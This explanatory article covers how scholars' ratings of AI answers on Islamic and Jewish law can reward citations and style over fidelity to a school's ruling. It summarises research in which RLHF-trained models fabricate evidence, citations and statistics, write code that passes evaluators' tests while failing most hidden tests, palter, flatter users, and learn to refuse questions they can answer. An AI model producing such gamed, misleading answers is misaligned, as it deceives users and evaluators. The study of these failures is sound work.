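# How AI models can game expert raters of religious-law answers during training

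## What makes an answer right within a school of religious law?

Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, and halakha is Jewish religious law. Both cover marriage, food, trade, inheritance and burial as well as worship. Within each tradition, trained scholars derive the rules from a body of authoritative texts, and they have disagreed with one another for centuries. People now ask AI chatbots about these rules. A developer who wants better answers can ask scholars to grade a model's output and then train the model on the grades, but this works only if the graders reward answers that state the law correctly. It isn't obvious what counts as correct, because neither tradition has a single set of rulings.

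### Schools and the opinions they rely on

Muslim jurists draw on the Qur'an, hadiths (reports of what Muhammad said and did), the consensus of scholars and analogy. By the twelfth century almost every jurist belonged to a school, or madhhab, which is a tradition of interpretation with its own method and accepted rulings. Sunni Islam has four large schools. The Hanafi school predominates in South and Central Asia, the Maliki in North and West Africa, the Shafi'i in East Africa and Southeast Asia, and the Hanbali in parts of Arabia. Shi'i Muslims have their own schools. Different methods applied to the same texts yield different rulings, all of them legitimate. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on seven schools, therefore argues that an evaluator has to check whether an answer is coherent within a given school's method and cannot use one answer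 key for all schools.

Scholars within a school also disagree. The Shafi'i school relies on the opinion that a man who touches a woman's skin must repeat his ritual washing before he prays. The Hanafi handbook *al-Hidaya* takes the opposite view, and SeekersGuidance's *Dealing with differing opinions in Islam* treats both positions as strong. The same article mentions another Shafi'i opinion, that even touching one's mother or daughter undoes the washing. The school does not rely on that opinion, so someone who reported it as "the Shafi'i ruling" would be wrong.

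Shafi'i jurists call the opinion a school stands behind the *mu'tamad*, or relied-upon opinion. In *Al-Maqal Al-Ma'Thur Fi Al-Qawl Al-Mashhur* (2004), the Shafi'i scholar al-Akiti describes it as the opinion the school practises and teaches today, in lay terms its final or official position. Later jurists determine it by weighing the opinions they inherited. Al-Nawawi's *Minhaj*, a central Shafi'i manual, labels some opinions *mashhur* ("well known"), which usually means that the school's founder, al-Shafi'i, left conflicting opinions on the point and this is the stronger one. Not every opinion with that label became the relied-upon one, so someone can quote the *Minhaj* accurately and still misstate the school's position. Al-Akiti advises checking any such opinion against the latest manuals or with a living teacher. He adds that when a layperson asks about a disputed matter, the scholar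 need only state the relied-upon opinion.

The Maliki school uses *mashhur* differently, to mean the established opinion itself. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi set limits on how scholars could answer questions according to their rank. Those who had studied only the introductory books could answer only questions that those books treat explicitly, since a rule that looks general in a beginner's text may have an exception in an advanced one. Scholars who knew the range of opinions within the school still had to answer from the *mashhur*. Only those who had also mastered legal method could answer questions without precedent.

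### The funeral prayer for an absent person

Muslims ordinarily pray over their dead with the body in front of them. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) includes the question of whether they may also pray for someone who has died far away in FiqhQA, its set of test questions for AI models. The question is a clear example because the four Sunni schools split two against two on it and argue from the same event.

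When the Negus, the king of Abyssinia, died, Muhammad announced the death to his companions that same day, lined them up in rows and led the funeral prayer, even though the body was in Abyssinia. The two most respected hadith collections, those of al-Bukhari and Muslim, both contain the story, so jurists accept that it happened but disagree about what it permits other people to do.

The Maliki school does not prescribe the funeral prayer for someone who is absent. The Maliki jurist al-Khurshi, whom the fatwa website Islam Q&A quotes, held that only the Prophet could perform it. An earlier Maliki, Ibn Battal, pointed out that companions of Muhammad died in many other places and he prayed for none of them from afar. The Hanafi school reaches the same result and calls the prayer invalid. Azam's *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?* names four Hanafi works for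 the ruling. It also reports the explanation of Ibn al-Humam, who wrote one of the four, that the king's bier rose into Muhammad's presence, so the dead man was not absent for him.

The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools accept the prayer. Al-Nawawi stated it as the Shafi'i view, called the hadith sound and said that the other side had no valid reply to it. The general argument for accepting the prayer is that Muslims are to follow the Prophet's example unless someone shows that a particular act was specific to him, and that nobody has shown this about the prayer.

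The Hanbali case also shows that a school's ruling can differ from opinions attributed to its leading authorities. Al-Mardawi, a Hanbali jurist whose work sorts the school's opinions, wrote that the prayer is allowed in every case and that most of the school's jurists held this view. He also recorded a report that Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder, did not permit it, and the view, favoured by Ibn Taymiyya, that it is allowed only if nobody has yet prayed over the deceased. The majority view is the school's ruling, even though it contradicts a saying attributed to the founder. Islam Q&A quotes all of this at length, then concludes for itself that the soundest views are that one should pray only for a person over whom nobody has prayed, or only for a person who benefited the Muslims. Someone who asks for the Hanbali ruling could receive that conclusion in a learned answer with real references,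 but it would not be the position that al-Mardawi identifies as the school's.

### Rulings, fatwas and responsa

A ruling is a general position, such as "The Shafi'i school permits funeral prayer in absentia." A fatwa is a scholar's answer to someone's actual question, and it has to fit the ruling to the circumstances. Rasheed writes in *Funeral Prayer in Absentia* that the Shafi'i school permits the prayer only if the person praying is away from the town of the deceased. In 2020, Malaysia's lockdown kept people from funerals a few streets away, and someone asked the state religious authorities in Kuala Lumpur whether they could pray from home. The Federal Territory Mufti's Office answered in *Irsyad al Fatwa Series 484*. It started from al-Nawawi's general permission, then cited a later Shafi'i jurist, al-Malibari, who allowed the prayer for people who can't attend because of imprisonment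 or illness. The office reasoned that people under lockdown are in the same position and allowed them to pray from home.

That fatwa stayed within its school, but some fatwas do not. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's fatwa authority, holds in *An Introduction to the Fiqh of Muslim Minorities* that the situation of Muslims in non-Muslim countries can oblige a mufti, a scholar who issues fatwas, to rule against the established opinion of his own school. A fatwa is therefore uncertain evidence of what a school holds in general. A model that has read thousands of fatwas has read many justified exceptions, but may not have learned that they were exceptions. Atif and colleagues limited their test to rulings because fatwas are more specific and more flexible.

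The Jewish counterpart of a fatwa is the responsum, a rabbi's written reply to a question. Collections of responsa are a major source of halakha, alongside the Talmud and the later codes. As with fatwas, a lenient reply to a family in hardship may not apply to everyone.

### What "correct" means

Muslim jurists argued over whether God has one right answer to every disputed case. They largely agreed that humans could not identify such an answer if it existed, and in practice they treated all qualified jurists' opinions as equally likely to be right. So the four Sunni schools share no answer to "May I pray for my uncle, who died abroad?" If the questioner adds "I follow the Maliki school", the answer is no.

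Fadel (1996), in *The Social Logic of Taqlīd and the Rise of the Mukhataṣar*, studied Maliki writers from after the twelfth century and concluded that they wanted uniform rules and a limit on the discretion of judges and muftis. Following the doctrine of a school, or *taqlid*, gave them an objective basis for calling a ruling correct or incorrect. Earlier scholarship had tended to rank *ijtihad*, a jurist's independent reasoning, above *taqlid* and to regard the spread of *taqlid* as stagnation. In a later lecture, summarised by Harvard's Program in Islamic Law in *Islamic Legal Genres* (2021), Fadel argued that nobody else can evaluate an opinion produced by independent reasoning, because that reasoning is one person's mental effort. Short handbooks of a school's positions addressed this by fixing the doctrine in a form that others could consult. Scoring a model's answers likewise requires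 a standard that exists independently of the scorer.

Some Muslims would reject the premise because they follow no school and want the view with the best support in the hadith. Islam Q&A applied that standard to the absent funeral. The standard is coherent, but in that case it produced two "soundest" views and no choice between them. Naming a school doesn't settle everything either. Some situations are too new for any manual to cover, and later jurists settled each school's relied-upon opinion and could have decided otherwise. But for the many ordinary questions that the manuals cover, a statement about what the Maliki school holds is true or false in much the same way as a statement about French tax law.

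### Rice at Passover

Halakha has no madhhabs in the strict sense, but lines of authorities play a similar role. The best-known division is between Sephardi Jews, with roots in Spain and the Mediterranean, and Ashkenazi Jews, with roots in Germany and Eastern Europe. Both consult the *Shulchan Arukh*, the sixteenth-century code of Joseph Karo of Safed. Ashkenazim read it with the glosses of Moses Isserles of Krakow, and Karo's and Isserles's rulings often appear on the same page.

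One such page concerns Passover, when Jews may not eat leavened grain. Karo writes that rice and legumes (*kitniyot*) do not ferment into leaven and that one may cook with them. Directly below, Isserles adds, in the translation on Sefaria's *Ashkenazim and Kitniyot*: "Some prohibit. The custom in Ashkenaz is to be restrictive." He tells his readers not to depart from that custom. So the right answer to whether rice is permitted at Passover is yes for a Sephardi and no for an Ashkenazi, on the authority of the same paragraph of the code.

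The disagreement about rice has a different origin from the one about funerals. According to Peninei Halakha's *The Origins of the Ashkenazic Custom*, all but one of the sages in the Talmudic discussion allowed rice, and the prohibition began more than eight hundred years ago as a custom of some Rhineland communities, which spread to the rest within a few generations. The Ashkenazi ruling rests on that custom and not on the older sources, so even a good argument from those sources does not overturn it.

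The custom also has exact limits. The Hebrew text of the gloss, which appears in Sefaria's study page *פניני הלכה בעיון*, allows Ashkenazim to keep legumes in the house over Passover and to burn oil made from them, and it does not forbid a dish into which some have fallen. An answer telling an Ashkenazi family to remove lentils from the cupboard would be stricter than Isserles. Peninei Halakha's *The Practice of Prohibiting Kitniyot* reports that some leading later authorities described pious Jews who avoid rice because someone had once found wheat in it after cleaning. Some Sephardim follow this practice, but most Sephardi communities still eat rice.

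### Why developers need expert raters

Most people could not grade an answer to any of these questions, because they would need to know that *mashhur* means one thing to a Shafi'i and another to a Maliki, that a quotation from Ahmad ibn Hanbal may not give the Hanbali ruling, and that "permitted" and "recommended" are different legal categories. Azam says that the Shafi'i school recommends the absent funeral prayer and the Hanbali school permits it, but the reference answers of Atif and colleagues call it "prescribed" in both. So a developer hires expert raters, who are trained in the tradition and score answers by its standards.

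Even an expert rater can miss a fabricated source by only reading the answer. In *When Rabbis Meet AI* (Jewish Action, 2026), Yitzi Genack, a rabbi in Pittsburgh, describes asking an AI model for sources for a class. The model produced a paragraph from *Iggerot Moshe*, the responsa of the twentieth-century authority Moshe Feinstein, with an exact reference. Genack checked the volume and the passage was not there. Nothing in his account suggests that the paragraph looked wrong to him. He found the fabrication by opening the book, which a rater with many answers to score may not do.

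### How ratings train a model

In training on ratings, the developer has the model answer a question several times. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A person or a program scores each answer, and the developer then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with another question.

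Scholars are slow and expensive, and the cycle may need many thousands of scores. Developers therefore often collect a limited set of human ratings and use it to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what the raters would say. If the raters compared answers in pairs, the usual formula for the chance that they prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a chance of one half, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. Training adjusts r until these chances fit the choices the raters actually made. From then on r stands in for the scholars. Another option is an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers according to written instructions, sometimes with a reference answer beside it.

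In an invented case, a healthy man who follows the Shafi'i school skipped a funeral in his own town and asks whether he may pray for the deceased at home. Under the condition that Rasheed gives, he may not. The model writes three answers: a two-sentence no that states the condition, a fluent five-paragraph yes with the story of the Negus and an accurate quotation from al-Nawawi, and a bare yes. A rater who remembers that Shafi'is accept the prayer, but forgets the condition, scores them 4, 8 and 3 out of ten. A common training method compares each score with the average for that question, here 5. This makes the model more likely to give the long wrong answer (+3) and less likely to give the bare yes (−2) or, to a smaller degree, the only right answer (−1).

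The rater gave a rating, which is one reader's judgement of an answer, usually made quickly. The developer wanted fidelity, the agreement of an answer with what the named school holds. Establishing fidelity requires adjudication, in which several experts slowly check the answer against the school's books and resolve their disagreements. Adjudicators would have found the condition and reversed the order of the first two answers. Ratings are useful because they usually carry some information about fidelity and take a small fraction of the effort. But the training process receives only the number, and it reinforces whatever produced it.

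In the invented case, the score came partly from surface markers, which are features that raters associate with good answers but that a writer can supply without getting the ruling right. Examples include classical phrasing and a row of citations. Citations are decent evidence of knowledge in a human scholar, since someone who can name four Hanafi works on a minor point of funeral law has probably studied them. But a language model can easily produce the same titles whether or not it has the ruling right. If training raises the model's scores through such features while fidelity, which the scores are meant to measure, stays the same or falls, the result is called reward hacking. It requires only that some answers score better than others over many rounds of training, not that the model intend to deceive anyone.

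## How can training on expert ratings reward the wrong thing?

A developer who trains a model on scholars' ratings measures the fidelity of its answers only indirectly. Scholars give quick ratings instead of adjudicating each answer, and a reward model's predictions replace most of those ratings. Each substitution reduces the work of scoring but adds a new source of error. Training then favours the highest-scoring answers, which are more likely to be overrated than the model's answers as a whole.

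### Three scores for one answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated three scores in an experiment on reading comprehension and programming. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings. The same division works for religious law, where the three scores are adjudicated fidelity, the rating from one expert working through a queue of answers, and the reward model's prediction of that rating.

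In the invented case of the Shafi'i who skipped a funeral, the rater forgot the condition about the town and gave a fluent "yes" answer 8 out of 10. Adjudicators would fail that answer. A reward model learns from that 8 and thousands of other ratings, without the reasons behind them. If answers with the story of the Negus and a line from al-Nawawi often got high ratings, the reward model can fit the data by predicting high ratings for answers that contain them. It may then predict a 9 for an answer that includes both but gives a ruling no Shafi'i has ever held.

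A reward model that learns from many ratings averages out much of the difference between generous and severe raters. It can't average out a mistake that most raters share, because a shared mistake looks the same in the data as a shared standard. If most raters forget the condition about the town, training will teach the model to leave it out.

Training then reinforces the answers that the reward model ranks highest, which concentrates its remaining errors. Suppose the model badly overrates one answer in twenty. An answer can reach the top of the ranking because it is good or because it is overrated, so the overrated share of top-ranked answers can be far higher than 5 per cent. A developer who read answers at random would see the problem only 5 per cent of the time and might decide to tolerate it.

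### Picking the best of sixteen answers

A small calculation shows how much of a rising score can be real. A model writes sixteen answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest rating. Each answer has a fidelity F and a quantity of surface markers M. Both vary along a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of each other. The rating is

R = F + 2M.

The rating's variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.236. The highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the best-rated answer raises the rating by an average of 1.766 × 2.236, or about 3.95. Fidelity contributes one of the five units of variance, so on average one fifth of the rise, about 0.79, comes from fidelity and the rest from markers. Adjudicators choosing among the same sixteen answers would have raised fidelity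 by 1.77. Choosing by rating did improve the answers, but by less than half as much.

Suppose instead that F and M have a correlation of −0.6, so more faithful answers tend to look plainer. The variance of R falls to 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, and the covariance of F with R is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The best of sixteen is still rated above average, by 1.766 × √2.6 ≈ 2.85, but its fidelity is below average by 1.766 × 0.2 / √2.6 ≈ 0.22. The table adds a case in which faithful answers also look more learned.

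| Correlation of F and M | Change in rating | Change in markers | Change in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +4.80 | +1.69 | +1.43 |
| 0 | +3.95 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| −0.6 | +2.85 | +1.53 | −0.22 |

A developer who has only the ratings sees a sizable rise in all three cases. With these weights, fidelity falls whenever the correlation is below −0.5. Choosing from more answers then makes the drop in fidelity larger, from 0.22 to 0.31 with a hundred candidates.

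A reward model's errors reduce the gains further. Suppose its prediction is the rating plus an independent error with variance 4, and F and M are again independent. The answer with the highest predicted rating out of sixteen then has a predicted rating 5.30 above average, but its actual rating is 2.94 above average and its fidelity is 0.59 above average.

The independence assumption means that the model can supply classical phrasing and the names of books equally well for a right and a wrong ruling. That seems roughly true of a fluent language model and is much less true of a human student. The weight of 2 means that a typical difference in style and citations moves the rating twice as far as a typical difference in correctness. This figure is illustrative, and experiments would have to measure how much weight raters actually give citations. The weight will also vary by question, since a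 rater who knows the ruling by heart hardly needs style and citations, while a rater who doesn't know it has little else to judge by.

The negative correlation requires right answers to look plainer than wrong ones, as in the funeral question, where the right answer is a short no that rests on one condition and the wrong one can cite a famous hadith and a great jurist's general permission. Over a whole set of questions, the correlation could easily be positive, because a model trained on more text about a topic will tend to give both better references and better rulings. The bell curve is the least realistic assumption, because whether a school permits something is often a yes-or-no question, and F would then take only two values. A smooth F suits longer answers, in which an adjudicator could count the conditions and exceptions the model got right.

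### A general rule for the direction of change

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result that does not depend on the bell curve. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any feature of an answer, such as "states the wrong ruling". Light training makes a feature more common if its covariance with the reward is positive among the answers the model already writes before training, and less common if the covariance is negative. In the worked example, the covariance of fidelity with the rating was 1 in the independent case, where fidelity rose, and −0.2 in the correlated case, where it fell.

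Under heavy training, the highest-scoring answers dominate. When the best of N answers is selected by score, the change in a feature's average value equals N times the feature's covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. So a rare type of wrong answer with an extremely high score can dominate even if wrong answers score worse on average.

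Training on expert ratings can quickly make a wrong answer more common if raters prefer it. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and raters prefer a wrong answer with citations to a right one without them in 70 per cent of comparisons. The usual formula for reward models then gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the standard mathematical account of training, each unit of training strength multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 7/3. If the model gave the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time before this training, it will give it 37 per cent of the time at strength 1 and 76 per cent at strength 3. If it never gave the wrong answer, the odds stay at zero, so rulings that a model already gives consistently are at much less risk than rulings on which its answers vary.

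Shapira and colleagues also point out that only comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one can teach a reward model whether to reward correctness. When both answers give the correct ruling, a scholar's choice between them can only teach it about qualities such as style and completeness. A rating project that mostly covers easy questions would therefore produce very little data about law, because most of its comparisons would reflect only the scholars' taste.

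Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of N replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This is evidence about general knowledge and deference to users, not jurists' tastes. But one of the explanations they consider, that a rater who shares a misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it, would apply directly to jurists.

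### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In the worked example, extra selection pressure never turns a gain into a loss. Real training can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic demonstration. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised answers against a small reward model, its score kept climbing. The large model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

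d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = α/2β.

Gao and colleagues analysed scores that equal the truth plus independent noise, such as R = F + 2M, and derived the same division by variance that gave one fifth above. Such noise slows progress but can't reverse it. They attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better across the whole training set, and the reward model then keeps giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. In religious law, an answer with three references may usually be more careful than an answer with none. A reward model trained on no answers with thirty references could still predict an even higher rating for one.

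Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The threshold may well be different now, since the experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, but a project that can afford only a handful of scholars could still collect too few comparisons to train a reliable reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the rating data, provided the developer lets the model move far enough from its starting point to use them. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. Letting the model move further than the data can support risks the decline that Gao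 and colleagues saw. The rule closely fitted experiments with current open models. Aouad and colleagues concluded that reward optimisation resembles using noisy comparisons to choose among draws from a bell curve, which gives some support to the simple model of the sixteen answers.

Both experiments treat the large model's score as the truth. In the three-score account, that score corresponds to the scholars' ratings, and nothing in the experiments corresponds to fidelity. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. More data helps the reward model match the scholars' ratings, but it doesn't make those ratings more faithful to the school. Developers can also collect new ratings on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows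 the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

### The first demonstration with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested the remaining link, between ratings and the truth, by checking whether ordinary training would make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks in which they could establish the correct answer. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two possible answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

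For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments for that task and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompts. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated the raters. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two humans' verdicts and only 0.49 between actual correctness and human verdicts.

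After training, 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science and electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

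Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness hardly improved in any of them. The table also shows the evaluators' overall error rate and their false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accepted as right.

| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
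| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Carelessness does not explain the change, because the reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

Even before training, the model fabricated evidence for wrong answers, but evaluators often noticed that the evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the fabricated evidence fitted the argument. In one wrong answer about open-access publishing, the trained model made up statistics about its economic benefits, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also argued more consistently for its wrong choices, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. On programming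 problems, the trained model's wrong answers passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves. One of these programs passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but it was laid out clearly enough for the evaluator to find the error.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. The models became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less. So the problem lay in the reward rather than in training itself. But on the reading task, the more accurate model's explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often marked themselves unsure, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings.

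### What later work changed

The size of these effects is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task had never received the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but could not check whether it was true. The model in training was given only about the first 482 tokens of the passage, which did not contain the answers to 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward did not favour correct answers.

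Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model, having it reason step by step and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent along with the reward, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the programming experiment or the training with the task-specific reward model. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original team told them that it had deliberately limited the information to make the design realistic, since human evaluators can't read everything either.

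The percentages in the table are therefore a better guide to training where the grader can't see the source, and a poor guide to well-run training. A developer could easily set up a religious-law project without the source, since a typical reward model would receive the question and the answer but not the relevant chapter of the *Minhaj*. The comparison isn't exact, because the reading passages were new to everyone, whereas a jurist has studied the law and a language model has probably read a good deal of it. But the rater and the reward model may both be guessing about a minor condition in a late manual. The repaired experiment suggests giving both the grader and the model the text that settles the question.

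*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on ratings can raise a model's ratings while making it less honest. After the training, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses received the top mark, far more than before. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering is a particular danger in law because an answer can quote al-Nawawi's general permission accurately but mislead by omitting the condition about the town.

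Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which parts of a grader's judgement a model carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The graders included LLM judges and a plain answer key. The grader's information about individual answers barely carried over, correcting about one extra answer per hundred new questions, but its preferences about form carried over reliably. When the grader rewarded long answers, the model wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

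Judges' doubts about a whole category also carried over to the trained model. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then gave no answer for 98 per cent of the capitals in this category that it could name before. It could still name most of them, since it got 94 per cent of these right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges had the same doubts. Neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed it.

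Nobody in this line of work has tested whether the same holds for religious law. If it does, a scholar who corrects a model on the absent funeral would improve little beyond that question, while the scholar's preference for long answers would spread to questions about food and trade. Raters who regularly marked down correct answers on one subject, such as modern finance, could teach the model to avoid that subject. Corrections spread less than preferences because training can only reward answers the model already produces. On a new question, the model has no grader and can rely only on the type of question and the form of its own answer.

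### Would trained jurists rate better?

The people who judged the reading answers for Wen and colleagues were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had no special knowledge of the passages. A Maliki jurist, by contrast, can reject the claim that the school prescribes prayer for the absent dead in less than three minutes. In the worked example, this kind of knowledge raises the weight on F. If the weight rises far enough, selecting answers by rating comes close to selecting them by fidelity.

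The closest evidence comes from science. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. The scientists caught errors that an outsider would have missed. One noticed that the model, when asked how certain optical devices are made, had accurately described their properties and uses instead. But only one of the ten deliberately checked the citations, and the others noticed wrong ones only by accident. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know models often invent citations and didn't have time to check bibliographic details. Giving them a list of error types to look for appeared to help them notice more.

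The second reason is that checking references takes time, which would limit any jurist with many answers to rate. Suppose that reading an answer with six references takes two minutes, and that finding and reading each cited passage takes five. In a seven-hour day, a rater could score 210 answers without checking the references, but only 13 if they checked them all. Someone who knows the law well can often recognize a false ruling from memory, but is much less likely to notice a false but plausible reference to a real work, as Genack's experience with *Iggerot Moshe* showed. Splitting the rating into separate criteria can direct raters' attention to the references, though models can learn to game those criteria too.

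Experts may also disagree so much that their ratings have little in common. In a study of mental-health professionals, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), agreement on how well AI responses handled boundaries was only 0.087, on a scale where 1 means that all variation in the ratings comes from the responses. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn a good deal about the individual raters. Naming a school in the question reduces this problem for jurists, because the school's books limit what they can reasonably disagree about. If the question doesn't name a school, a Hanafi and a Shafi'i who rate the same answer about the funeral prayer for an absent person will rightly give opposite scores, and the average will match neither school's position.

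Experts can judge answers more accurately when they have the evidence in front of them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on their own specialities, where a single claim can take hours to verify. They included hidden claims with known answers, most of them with planted errors such as misattributed citations. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly. In later rounds, AI agents challenged the recorded verdicts and submitted evidence, and the experts decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9 per cent, though part of the gain probably came from the agents, which grew stronger from round to round. For a question of fiqh or halakha, a developer could similarly give the rater the relevant page of the manual or code with the answer, so that the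 scholar can spend time reading the page instead of looking for it.

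## Do citations and classical style win higher ratings?

In the worked example with sixteen answers, surface markers had twice the weight of fidelity, but that figure was invented. Several research groups have measured how much citations affect ratings in web search, scientific questions and short factual answers. None of them studied religious law, and their results at first seem to contradict one another.

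### Votes from ordinary users and from researchers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks through a public website. A visitor typed a question, two unnamed models searched the web and answered with citations, and the visitor could vote for the better answer. The researchers fitted the votes with the formula that reward models use for pairs of answers, adding terms for the two answers' differences in length, number of citations and other features. A positive coefficient means answers with more of the feature tended to win.

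Longer answers tended to win (coefficient 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209). A coefficient of 0.209 means that an answer one unit higher on the normalised scale has a 55 per cent chance of beating an otherwise equal answer.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also split each answer into claims and compared every claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to a loosely related page or to a source that the answer went slightly beyond, and a reader would have to open the page to notice. The analysis is correlational, and answers that make more claims usually have more citations of both kinds, so the two coefficients may be similar partly because users like fuller answers.

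*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. It started with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers and an hour of training, and collected 20,832 votes. Both models received the same thirty passages from papers, and a program removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting from their answers. The researchers voted differently from the public, as the coefficients show.

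| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues: ordinary users | Zhao and colleagues: researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Suppose one answer has one more unit of supporting citations than another and one fewer unit of irrelevant ones. By these coefficients, ordinary users would prefer it 50.5 per cent of the time and researchers about 58 per cent. The researchers rewarded accurate citation, but only modestly. The comparison is rough because the units are not exactly the same in the two studies.

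Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites six books once each has H = 2.58. An answer that cites one book five times and another once also has six citations, but its H is only 0.65.

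Hou and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's lead over its rival in variety of works cited raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in its lead in number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive coefficient for number, but they had not separated number from variety. When variety is held fixed, extra citations mostly repeat the same works. Hou and colleagues also allowed for differences between models and subjects, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

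They found the same pattern in a second dataset, ResearchQA, with larger effects but only 169 comparisons. Variety added 11.7 points and number subtracted 6.5. Annotators there also took off 10.1 points when an answer's in-text citations did not match its reference list.

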